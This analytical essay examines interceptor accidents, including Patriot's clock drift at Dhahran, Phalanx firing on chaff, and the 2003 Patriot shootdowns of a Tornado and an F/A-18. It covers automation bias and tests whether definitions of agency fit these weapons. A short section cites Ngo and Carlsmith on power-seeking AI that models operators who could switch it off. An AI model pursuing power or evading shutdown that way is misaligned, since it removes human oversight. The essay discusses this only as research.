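On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit an Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base never fired, and its operators had no correct information to misread. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, traces the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time and gives the figures.

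When the radar detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where it will be at the next look and examines only that part of the sky, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the computer confirms it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. Otherwise there is no track and nothing to engage.

The prediction depends on the object's speed and on the time. The computer counted time in whole tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched it on, and had to convert this count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary numbers, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut the number short. Each tick therefore lost about 0.0000000954 seconds. Alpha Battery, the unit at the air base, had been running for about 100 hours, which is 3,600,000 tenths of a second:

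3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 s ≈ 0.343 s

A Scud travels far in a third of a second. In the table's last column, the shift is assumed to grow in proportion to running time, starting from the 20 percent Israeli crews measured after 8 hours.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) | Shift as a share of the gate's width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
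| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

When the range gate has shifted by 50 percent, the Scud falls outside it and the system loses the target. GAO's distances correspond to a target speed of about 2,000 m/s, but elsewhere GAO gives the Scud's speed as roughly 3,750 miles an hour (about 1,680 m/s). At that lower speed the final shift would be about 575 meters, still about four times the shift at which the system loses the target.

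The Army's Patriot office received the Israeli measurements on February 11, two weeks before the attack, and released corrected software on February 16. On February 21 it warned crews that "very long run times" could cause trouble, but did not tell them how long that was. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

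GAO does not state which mode the battery was in, but the mode hardly matters, because the system never presented a target to an operator or to the automatic firing logic. It failed because of a fixed calculation that its designers had written for a different use, in which the battery would face Soviet aircraft and change sites after a few hours. Patriot corrects a missile's course by feedback, but it did not check its clock against an outside measurement, so the error kept growing. A system can be strongly goal-directed in Nagel's sense when it faces disturbances its designers foresaw, and still be unable to correct a fault in its own arithmetic.

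### Phalanx and the wrong target

Phalanx has also made such mistakes. On the same day as the Dhahran attack, the battleship *Missouri* released chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse an incoming missile's radar. A Phalanx in automatic mode on the nearby frigate *Jarrett* fired at the chaff, and four of its rounds struck the *Missouri* without hurting anyone. The mount, not a person, had selected the target by applying its tests to a radar echo, and those tests could not distinguish chaff from a threat.

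In June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* was supposed to fire its Phalanx at a target towed by an American A-6 attack aircraft. The gun hit the aircraft instead, and its two crew members ejected and survived. By the usual account, the ship's gunnery officer ordered the shot too early, while the A-6 was still within range, and the mount then locked onto it. On that account, the officer's early order and the gun's targeting rule, which did not distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy ones, both contributed to the accident.

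Both shots can fairly be called the machine's selection, though only in a limited sense. The fire unit picked an object that its crew did not intend, but it would have responded the same way to any echo that passed the same tests, and it had no way to detect that the result defeated the gun's purpose.

### The Tornado

Patriot's worst accidents came in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when it shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. But a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defense in that war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that Iraq fired at areas it was defending, and the task force counted eight of the engagements as certain successes and one as probable.

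The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The crew's screen showed the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The computer queried the aircraft's identification system and got no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they launched.

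Several things had already gone wrong by then:

- Engineers had based the computer's criteria on the many kinds of anti-radiation missile in the world. The inquiry thought that they should have drawn them much more narrowly, around what Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado's encrypted identification system had a fault, probably in its power supply, that did not show in the cockpit.
- The battery could also have queried the aircraft in a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes.
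- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighboring unit and saw little of the wider air picture.

The inquiry lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the causes. Here "autonomous" means only that the battery was working without a proper link to its headquarters. A battery that is autonomous in this military sense could still be operated entirely by hand.

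The inquiry does not name the firing mode. The Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operating protocol in the war as largely automatic, and Hawley, the Army psychologist, attributes the losses to the decision to put the system in automatic mode. But in the British account, the crew decided to fire and launched the missile. If that is right, the fire unit and its crew acted together. The machine misapplied a fixed rule, and the crew, correctly following their own rules of engagement, accepted the result. The inquiry added that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

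### Self-defense without a self

In 2003, Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles, not to provide general air defense. Its crews could fire at other targets only to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The American investigation accordingly found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", as the Pentagon news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports.

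The self-defense in this case had two parts, and neither amounts to a machine looking after itself. Self-defense seems like a sign of agency because an animal that fights off an attacker seems to have an interest in its own survival.

The soldiers had the right to fire in self-defense. They were the ones in danger, and the rule let them shoot without asking their superiors for permission. The computer classified the incoming object by comparing its speed, flight path and missing identification reply with stored criteria. Those criteria describe the object and contain nothing about what the battery is or why its loss would be bad.

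The same holds for Patriot's list of places to defend. In the 1987 version, the radar and launchers are on that list only if the crew enters them. If a crew entered the coordinates of an empty field by mistake, Patriot would defend the field by the same steps, and at the same priority number it would defend the field just as well as it defends its own radar. So Patriot can protect itself by following a rule, without representing itself as a thing to preserve. An observer who saw only the launch at the Tornado could easily conclude that Patriot had a survival instinct.

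Self-protective behavior seems to be weak evidence of agency in animals too when it is only a reflex. Evolution supplied the blink just as engineers supplied Patriot's rule. The evidence is stronger if an animal also protects itself in ways that nothing prepared it for, and no inquiry has found a Patriot doing that.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. They kept fire units in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This precaution led directly to the next accident, which Hawley describes.

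Radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion headquarters above the fire units, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the fire units were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley writes that the director either did not know about the mode or forgot it in the rush.

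The interceptor was a PAC-3. Its seeker searched for a ballistic missile that wasn't there and found a nearby American F/A-18 fighter instead. The interceptor hit the fighter, killing the pilot.

Of all the accidents, this one comes closest to a choice by a machine, though it is hard to say which machine. The director's order released the shot, the fire unit's fixed logic turned that order into a launch at a phantom target, and the missile acquired the F/A-18 in flight. No person or computer on the ground ever selected the aircraft. The case resembles Scheffler's 1959 thought experiment about a cat waiting at an empty mousehole, because the missile's original target did not exist, but the missile went on to hit the F/A-18 instead.

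Still, the seeker's action was closer to a lock than to a decision. It had no alternative to weigh the F/A-18 against and could not represent the difference between its intended target and the one it found. A missile that could register that difference and hold off would have spared the pilot and had a better claim to agency.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for failing to stop the missile after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging unfairly with hindsight, and that the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

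### Why the crews believed the machine

Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it automation bias. Hawley had warned the Army about it in 1992, in an unpublished paper on air-defense command. He believes success against Scuds in 1991 had made the Army complacent. Anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war led to no action, and the Army later cut the training and experience of its crews. After the 2003 losses, a senior specialist on the Army's investigating team told Hawley that the old paper had "predicted everything that happened".

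The commanding general of the Army's air-defense center, Michael Vane, described the problem in an email as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to Hawley, people are bad at watching a reliable machine for long periods. Their attention drifts, and they lose the habit of doing the task themselves, which makes them slow to grasp an unusual situation. Training in 2003 made this worse because it rewarded crews for performing fixed drills quickly. The British inquiry found that the Army taught crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

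Trusting the computer was dangerous even if it rarely erred, because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. By the Defense Science Board's figures, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions while Iraq fired nine missiles at areas Patriot defended. If the computer had wrongly labeled just one friendly flight in 10,000 as a threat, it would have produced about four false threats alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that fired at every labeled threat would have been wrong nearly one time in three. The actual record was not so far from this. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements destroyed friendly aircraft.

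The Defense Science Board thought the automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but fitted the war in Iraq badly, and it recommended more operator involvement and control. Hawley is less hopeful about this remedy. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever the rules require, and that it may be unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex one reliably. He reported in 2017 that the Army had improved its training since 2003, but that similar errors still occurred in tests whenever events did not follow the script.

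On paper, the boundary of a system that needs an operator's approval includes the operator. But if the operator always approves, removing that person would not change which targets the system engages, and the fire unit alone explains the outcome. Hawley's account may still attribute too much to the operators' habits of mind. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, a warning that a missile was heading for them, and no link to anyone with better information. More suspicion would have helped only by making them wait, which would have meant risking their lives on the warning being wrong.

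### Meaningless control

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts cataloged the automated features of 28 air-defense systems and studied accidents involving four of them. The accidents were the *Vincennes* and Patriot cases, the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and the shooting down of a Ukrainian airliner in Iran in 2020.

Bode and Watts argue that human control over particular shots has become meaningless in two ways. The systems are too fast and the task too complex for operators to deliberate. And as militaries have delegated one function after another to machines, people have come to accept less and less human involvement as "control". Bode and Watts call the role left to operators "minimal but impossibly complex".

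Bode and Watts argue that operators have real control only if they (1) understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, (2) understand the situation around them, and (3) can question the machine's judgment instead of over-trusting it. The 2003 accidents show failures of the first two conditions. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case did not have the system's targeting method and weaknesses in mind at the critical moment, and the Patriot crew in the Tornado case, cut off from headquarters, lacked the necessary understanding of the situation.

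Bode and Watts chose cases in which an aircraft went down, so they can show how control fails but not how often, and they have less to say about engagements like Patriot's nine successes in Iraq. The *Vincennes* case also fits their argument awkwardly, because a crew that had deferred to the recorded altitude would have known that the airliner was climbing.

When people lose control, the machine does not necessarily gain agency. A sea mine can sink a ship with nobody in control at that moment, but few people would say the mine decided to. Bode and Watts ask who controls the use of force, and in some of these cases the answer could be that neither a person nor a machine exercised any control that involved judgment.

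### From the Red Sea to the Iran war

A more recent accident was the reverse of the one on the *Vincennes*. Shortly before 2 a.m. on December 22, 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg*, another Aegis ship, fired two missiles at American F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first destroyed its target after the crew ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

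The ship's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had attacked the strike group that night. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's identification system and its data link to other ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks, and the sailors on watch did not know the identification system was down. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but for almost five minutes the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire.

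In 1988 the crew misreported correct information from their equipment, while in 2024 the crew trusted information that was wrong. Navy investigators still held the captain responsible in the 2024 case, finding that the decision to shoot "was wrong when measured against the totality of information" available. The U.S. Navy summary also cites a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup" from others on the ship. Public accounts do not state which mode Aegis was in, but given this finding, investigators almost certainly regarded the decision as a human one.

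The war between the United States, Israel and Iran, which began in 2026, has brought more such losses, but few involve automated interceptors. On the night of March 1, U.S. time, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the American command for the region, attributes the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests a ground-based missile battery. However, Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* cites press reports of initial findings that one Kuwaiti fighter fired all three missiles. If so, a pilot made the mistake. A pilot was also responsible for the loss of an American F-16 that crashed on December 4, which another American aircraft had shot down, according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*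 (Toropin, 2026).

A Patriot was involved in an explosion in Bahrain on March 9 that injured 32 people and wrecked homes on the island of Sitra. The American military attributed the damage to an Iranian drone strike. Twelve days later, Bahrain's government acknowledged that a Patriot was involved but said it had been intercepting a drone (Landay, Pell and El Dahan 2026). Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, concluded with moderate-to-high confidence that American troops operated the Patriot. They found no debris from an Iranian drone and thought the interceptor had caused most of the damage.

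No public account gives the battery's mode or establishes whether an operator ordered the launch, so the explosion cannot be used as evidence that a machine did or did not make the decision. Much of the public record on Patriot in this war lacks the same information, because armies seldom disclose a battery's mode unless something has gone wrong badly enough to require an inquiry.

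## How AI's own definitions of an agent classify an interceptor, 1995–2026

Accident investigators can often establish who gave an order, but they have no agreed test for whether a machine made a decision. AI researchers began arguing about such a test in the 1990s, when they started calling many of their programs "agents". Interceptors count as agents under some of their definitions but not others. It is fairest to apply the definitions to the best candidate for an agent, the whole fire unit in automatic mode.

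### Four conditions from 1995

In their 1995 survey *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings described a "weak" notion of agency that they considered fairly uncontroversial. It defines an agent as a computer system with autonomy, reactivity, social ability and pro-activeness.

An autonomous system operates without direct intervention by people and has some control over its actions and internal state. Phalanx and Patriot both meet this definition in automatic mode, but Patriot does not in semi-automatic mode. A Patriot fire unit can therefore gain or lose autonomy when someone changes its mode, although its computer tracks and ranks targets the same way in both.

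A reactive system perceives its surroundings and responds to changes in time. Interceptors exist to do this, and both pass easily.

Social ability means interacting with other agents, possibly including people, through a communication language. The original Phalanx hardly communicates with anything. Patriot comes closer because it sends IFF queries and acts on the replies. But Wooldridge argued in *Intelligent Agents*, a 1999 textbook chapter, that social ability requires more than exchanging data: an agent must negotiate and cooperate with others who have their own aims. Patriot fails this stricter test because it can send a pilot only one fixed query.

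A pro-active system takes the initiative in pursuing a goal, rather than only responding to its surroundings. Phalanx sweeps the sky without prompting, and Patriot can fire again after a miss, but the sweep is a constant routine and every shot responds to a tracked target.

Wooldridge noted that goal-directed behavior is easy to build, since any computer procedure is written to achieve a result its programmer wanted. It is harder to build a system that detects when the assumptions behind its procedure have become false. Patriot failed to do this when its clock drifted at Dhahran, so it shows little initiative at best.

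Phalanx has only two of the four properties, which is surprising for a "weak" notion. Wooldridge relaxed the test in his 1999 chapter, where he defined an agent as any computer system that can act autonomously in its environment to meet its design objectives, and wrote that "any control system can be viewed as an agent". He used the other three properties to distinguish *intelligent* agents. By this definition, Phalanx and Patriot are both agents, but not intelligent ones.

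Wooldridge and Jennings also described a stronger notion of an agent, common among AI researchers, which requires designers to conceive or build the system using ideas that normally apply to people, such as belief and intention. Patriot's software has a category called "assumed friend", which is one of four bands on a point scale. The name sounds like a belief, but the machine would have behaved identically if engineers had named the bands A to D, so a test that depends on their vocabulary is a poor guide to what the machine is.

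### The definition that admits a thermostat

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996), Franklin and Graesser compared ten definitions of an agent and proposed a broader one. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time, pursuing its own agenda and affecting what it senses later. A payroll program does not qualify, because it runs once and stops, and the checks it prints do not normally change what it reads next.

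Phalanx meets every condition in Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent. Its closed-loop spotting tracks its own shots, so its actions affect what it senses next. It also has "its own agenda," because the definition counts goals that someone else designed into the system. Patriot meets the conditions for the same reasons.

Under the definition, an agent also must not need another entity to supply its input or interpret its output. A PAC-3 near its target therefore qualifies as an agent, but an older Patriot missile, which depends on the ground computer, does not, and neither does a Phalanx round. Since Franklin and Graesser allow agents to contain smaller agents, a fire unit that launches a PAC-3 is one agent releasing another.

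Franklin and Graesser hold that a system is an agent only in relation to some environment. A robot whose only sensors are cameras, for example, stops being an agent in the dark. By this reasoning, the Patriot at Dhahran had stopped being an agent with respect to Scuds, because its clock error made it search for them in the wrong place, but it may have remained one with respect to aircraft. After 100 hours, the error would have shifted the search window for an aircraft flying at 250 m/s by only about 86 meters. If that window was as wide as the one for Scuds, the system would have kept track of the aircraft until the shift reached about 137 meters.

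Franklin and Graesser accepted that a thermostat also meets their definition, and admitted that the class was probably too large to be useful without further division. Interceptors fit well into one category they cite, the researcher Brustoloni's "regulation agent," which reacts to each input as it arrives and always knows what to do, but neither plans nor learns. Phalanx matches this description almost completely.

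### Which rung of the ladder?

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook (1995), defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as hands or motors. The chapter applies this definition even to a clock, as a degenerate case that perceives nothing. Russell and Norvig meant the idea as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization", and thought the useful question was what kind of agent a thing is.

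Their book arranges agents in order of sophistication, which Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, summarize:

- A simple reflex agent responds only to what it perceives at the moment, by fixed rules. A thermostat is the usual example.
- A model-based reflex agent also follows fixed rules, but keeps an internal record of the world, as a robot vacuum does when it remembers where it has been.
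- A goal-based agent uses its model to check whether possible actions would achieve an aim.
- A utility-based agent scores the possible outcomes and picks the action with the best expected score.
- A learning agent improves with experience.

Phalanx is a model-based reflex agent rather than a simple reflex agent, because one of its tests requires an object's heading, which a single radar echo does not reveal. Its computer has to combine several echoes into a track before it can apply its fixed rules. A track is only processed radar input, which is the only real argument for calling Phalanx a simple reflex agent, but a robot vacuum's record of where it has been is also only processed input, and that record counts as a model.

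Patriot barely qualifies as a goal-based agent, because its computer checks an action against an aim when it holds fire until a launch is likely to succeed. The same argument applies more weakly to Phalanx, whose software calculates the best range at which to open fire. Patriot's ranking of threats would not be enough to qualify it, because the ranking sorts targets, while a goal-based agent evaluates its own possible actions.

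Patriot falls short of a utility-based agent. Suppose that it has one missile left and two bombers in view. One threatens a priority-1 airfield, and the missile has a 60 percent chance of stopping it. The other threatens a priority-2 depot, with a 95 percent chance. If the airfield is worth 10 points and the depot 8, the expected savings are

airfield: 0.60 × 10 = 6.0
depot: 0.95 × 8 = 7.6

A utility-based agent would defend the depot, but the queue in the Army's 1987 manual puts the airfield first because it sorts by priority before anything else. An observer could reproduce that order by assigning the airfield a far higher value than the depot, but the computer doesn't multiply by any such value.

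Russell and Norvig call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behavior, and neither Phalanx nor Patriot learns. They note that the word has also come to mean "not under the immediate control of a human", the sense in which people call weapons autonomous. Phalanx in automatic mode is highly autonomous in this military sense but barely autonomous by Russell and Norvig's definition.

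By this distinction, an interceptor isn't necessarily deciding just because nobody worked out its answers beforehand. Nobody could have done so, because a table that described each target by distance, bearing, elevation and speed, in 100 steps each, would need 100⁴ = 10⁸ rows for one target and 10⁴⁸ for six at once. The computer uses a short program instead of the table, and the programmers supplied the whole method. Russell and Norvig say that an agent built on such a table would have no autonomy, because the calculation of the best action is entirely built in. That seems just as true of the short program.

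Their example of built-in behavior is a dung beetle that plugs its nest with a ball of dung. If someone takes the ball away, the beetle still makes the motions of plugging the nest. The Phalanx that fired at a cloud of chaff in 1991 similarly followed a good procedure in a situation its designers had not built it to recognize.

### The objection that this lets in too much

Calling Phalanx an agent tells us very little if thermostats and clocks are agents too. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) makes the common objection that a thermostat merely reacts, with no internal process for evaluating alternatives. Wooldridge and Jennings worried in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise" term, and the title of *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) suggests that it has.

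One reply is to require that describing a system as an agent be useful. Wooldridge and Jennings quote the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who observed that we could coherently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. The description gains us nothing, because we already have a simpler one. They therefore suggest that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description must mention beliefs and desires, an idea they take from Dennett's intentional stance. This definition excludes the light switch and almost certainly Phalanx.

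Franklin and Graesser instead treat the broad class as a starting point, much as mathematicians define a general kind of space and then add properties to get the spaces they want to study. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne likewise accept in their 2013 lecture slides that some agents are trivial, "because the decision making they do is trivial".

I think the second reply works for engineers, who lose nothing by starting with a broad definition and narrowing it later. It doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a Patriot battery chose to shoot down an aircraft. That person now has to ask how trivial the battery's decision-making is, and the broad definitions give no way to measure that.

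### A standard that a bacterium can meet

In *Defining Agency* (2009), the cognitive scientists Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde wrote that most definitions of an agent were too loose. They took living cells as their model instead of software, and required an agent to define its own individuality, be the source of its activity, and regulate that activity by its own norms.

A cell defines its own individuality because its chemistry builds and repairs the membrane that separates it from everything else. A Patriot fire unit does nothing comparable, so people decide where it ends, and they can extend it to include another radar.

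Phalanx does better as a source of activity. It turns its own mount and fires its own gun, and the incoming missile does neither.

The condition about norms is the hardest to meet. Food is good for a bacterium because the bacterium falls apart without it, whether or not anyone else cares. When Phalanx misses, the miss is bad for the ship and its crew. Defending the ship also helps preserve Phalanx, which could be compared to a cell preserving itself, but this is a side effect of where people mounted it. Phalanx would defend an unimportant barge just as hard, and Patriot would do the same for an empty field.

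This standard requires an agent to have something at stake, so a bacterium meets it without planning. Phalanx and Patriot do not meet it, and more computing power would not bring an interceptor any closer.

### Definitions built for dangerous AI

Some researchers who want to know which future AI systems might pursue goals against human wishes require much more of an agent. Richard Ngo, in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), lists six traits, each a matter of degree, and offers the list as a starting point.

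| Ngo's trait | Phalanx | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness: understands that it is part of the world and affects it | Tracks its own rounds, but has no model of itself | Uses its own position and its missiles' flight times, but has no model of itself |
| Planning: considers many sequences of actions, including long ones | Fire or hold, over seconds | Target, launcher and moment, mostly one launch at a time |
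| Consequentialism: picks the plan with the best outcome | Shrinks the measured miss | Uses the priorities people entered |
| Scale: cares about effects far away and long afterwards | A few miles, about a minute | Tens of kilometers, a few minutes |
| Coherence: unified behind one plan | High | High |
| Flexibility: adapts plans as circumstances change | Re-aims when the target swerves | Re-ranks targets every second and can fire again |

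The interceptors score well only on coherence, which is easy for a system like Phalanx because it has just one task, so its plans can't conflict as a person's can. They score lowest on planning, which mostly explains their other low scores. A system that never considers a sequence of actions has little use for a long time horizon and no alternative outcomes to compare.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith worries about a narrower class of systems that have both "agentic planning" and "strategic awareness". Systems with agentic planning use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining and keeping power over people and the environment would bring the systems.

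Patriot might meet Carlsmith's planning criterion, if choosing a launcher and when to fire counts as a one-step plan. It has no strategic awareness, since its records cover tracks, places and missiles but not the operators who might switch it off. Carlsmith's criteria pick out machines that might seek power, so failing them does not make a machine safe, and Patriot would have failed them on the night it shot down the Tornado.

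Adlam and colleagues set another strict test in physics when they asked whether a purely quantum system could be an agent. They require an agent, at minimum, to build a model of the world that includes its own place in it, use the model to compare the likely results of alternative actions, and reliably perform the best one. They accept that others call thermostats agents, but they are interested in the kind of agency people show in everyday deliberation, such as deciding whether to walk or take the bus.

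Phalanx fails the requirement to compare actions. Patriot comes close to meeting it, since its model includes its own position and it checks a launch against a standard before making it. But it does not predict how two courses of action would turn out and compare them, as the person at the bus stop does.

### The definitions of 2025 and 2026

AI products have since given the word "agent" a new everyday meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Phalanx in automatic mode fits that definition. Anthropic reserves the term for systems in which a large language model directs its own process and its use of tools, which excludes every interceptor from the 1980s. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) requires software that includes at least one AI model, so a Phalanx with a trained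 image classifier might qualify even though the present one does not. That would be odd if the classifier did not change what the gun fired at.

A more careful proposal comes from Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper about personal assistants that are always on. Ferreira sets a minimum of five elements, each of which a system must have at least in part:

- standing intent, a commitment that lasts from one action to the next
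- situated perception
- significance appraisal, a judgment of how much the situation matters
- constrained selection, meaning a choice among permitted behaviors only
- feedback with revision

A thermostat fails on significance appraisal because it only compares the temperature with a number, so it is not an agent. Ferreira calls it a "delegated system" because its setting is a small mandate that a person gives it and can withdraw. A system that has a mandate and also meets the minimum for agency is a "delegated agent".

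Both interceptors have a mandate in the settings their crews enter. They also have at least traces of four elements: they hold their settings between engagements, perceive the sky, respect no-fire zones, and correct their aim or fire again. Ferreira gives the thermostat partial credit for feedback because it senses the effect of its own switching, so closed-loop spotting must earn at least as much. Whether the interceptors qualify as agents therefore depends on appraisal, for which there are two tests.

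Appraisal must first draw on something the system keeps beyond its current input. Ferreira says a simple chatbot does not meet this requirement, even though it reads the whole conversation, because the conversation is its input. Phalanx probably does not meet it either, because its track is similarly a record of recent radar echoes. Patriot meets it because it also stores a list of places to defend and calculates how long each shot can wait.

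Appraisal also requires weighing how much the situation matters, rather than checking a fixed condition. Patriot's queue seems to do this because it sorts targets by importance and urgency. But Ferreira does not count it as appraisal when a rule passes along a message because the sender is marked as important and the calendar shows a meeting. A skeptic could call the queue the same kind of rule with eight levels of importance.

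Phalanx is therefore a delegated system, like the thermostat. Patriot is too, unless its queue counts as weighing, which would make it a delegated agent. In cases this close, Ferreira asks scorers to mark the deciding element and, where useful, give the alternative verdict.

Lassiter and Bent treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree and set no cutoff. Their compendium sorts tests of AI agents under five dimensions: environmental interaction, autonomy, goal-directed behavior, temporal coherence, and learning and adaptation. Phalanx does well on interaction within its narrow environment and on autonomy once the crew has switched it on. It pursues an objective but cannot form its own, and it does not learn.

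Temporal coherence means staying consistent in memory, context and intent, which the PAC-3 that hit the F/A-18 in 2003 did not do.

Many of the compendium's metrics measure skill and cannot show whether something is an agent. One navigation metric multiplies success (1 or 0) by the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken. A missile that flew 22 km to hit a target 20 km away would score 20 ÷ 22 = 0.91. That is higher than many robots score when looking for a piece of furniture, but it would not make the missile more of an agent.

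*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase, et al., 2026) treats agency as a continuum. A system shows agency by pursuing assigned goals without explicit procedural instructions, acting without a human intermediary, and adapting to unforeseen circumstances. Interceptors act without an intermediary, but they follow explicit procedures and adapt only to what their designers foresaw. The study leaves out narrow rule-based systems, so it does not count interceptors as agents, even though they fire without human approval. It does cover systems like Agent Network, which the U.S. Department of War launched in June 2026 to scan intelligence and offer commanders options.

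### The verdicts together

| Definition | Phalanx | Patriot | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | No | Borderline | Initiative and social ability |
| Wooldridge, 1999 | Agent, not intelligent | Agent, not intelligent | Flexibility |
| Franklin and Graesser | Yes | Yes | Nothing; both meet every condition |
| Russell and Norvig | Yes, model-based reflex | Yes, barely goal-based | Checking its own actions against an aim |
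| Barandiaran and colleagues | No | No | Norms of its own |
| Ngo | Very low | Low | Planning |
| Carlsmith | No | No | Strategic awareness |
| Adlam and colleagues | No | Nearly | Comparing alternative actions |
| Ferreira | No, a delegated system | Borderline | Weighing what matters |
| Lassiter and Bent | Low degree | Low degree | Learning |
| Richard and colleagues | No | No | Adapting to the unforeseen |

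Whether an interceptor counts as an agent most often depends on whether it compares possible actions by their results. Adlam and colleagues state this condition outright, and it determines a machine's level in the textbook ranking of agents. It is also most of what Ngo means by planning and a large part of what Ferreira means by appraisal. Definitions without this condition count a thermostat as an agent, unless they require something else that an interceptor lacks, such as a stake in its own survival.

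Phalanx does almost no comparing of options. Patriot compares a short list of options that people set for it, which is why it keeps coming out as a borderline case. To qualify more clearly as an agent, it would have to weigh launching a missile now against saving it for a larger raid ten minutes later, which is not among the nine engagement steps in the 1987 manual. A fire unit that made that comparison, and sometimes let a lesser target through as a result, would meet most of the strict conditions that concern choice, but it would still have no norms of its own and no strategic awareness.

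## Weapons rules that define autonomy without agency, 2012–2026

Governments had to write rules for weapons that fire by themselves before philosophers agreed on what an agent is, so most asked which steps of an engagement a person still performs. An official can usually answer that from the manual and the control panel, without a theory of machine goals.

### Three categories of weapon

The Pentagon issued its rules, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. A revised edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines three categories:

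- An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose operators can step in and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

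*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as the most commonly cited, though none is universally accepted. The 2012 version used the phrase "a human operator", which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time. The 2023 version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so one machine still cannot count as another's operator.

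These definitions depend on whether a person selects the target, not on goals, planning or learning. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, time the shot and guide the missile, provided that a person selects the specific target or target group. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a target group, but a type of aircraft does not. A crew that puts Phalanx in automatic mode has therefore not selected a target, although it has decided to shoot at whatever meets the gun's criteria.

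In automatic mode, Phalanx and Patriot are autonomous weapons by this definition, and operator-supervised ones because an operator can override them. The label "operator-supervised" may reflect the existence of an override more than a person's ability to use it in time. A Phalanx fires four rounds, the number that struck the *Missouri* in 1991, in less than a tenth of a second.

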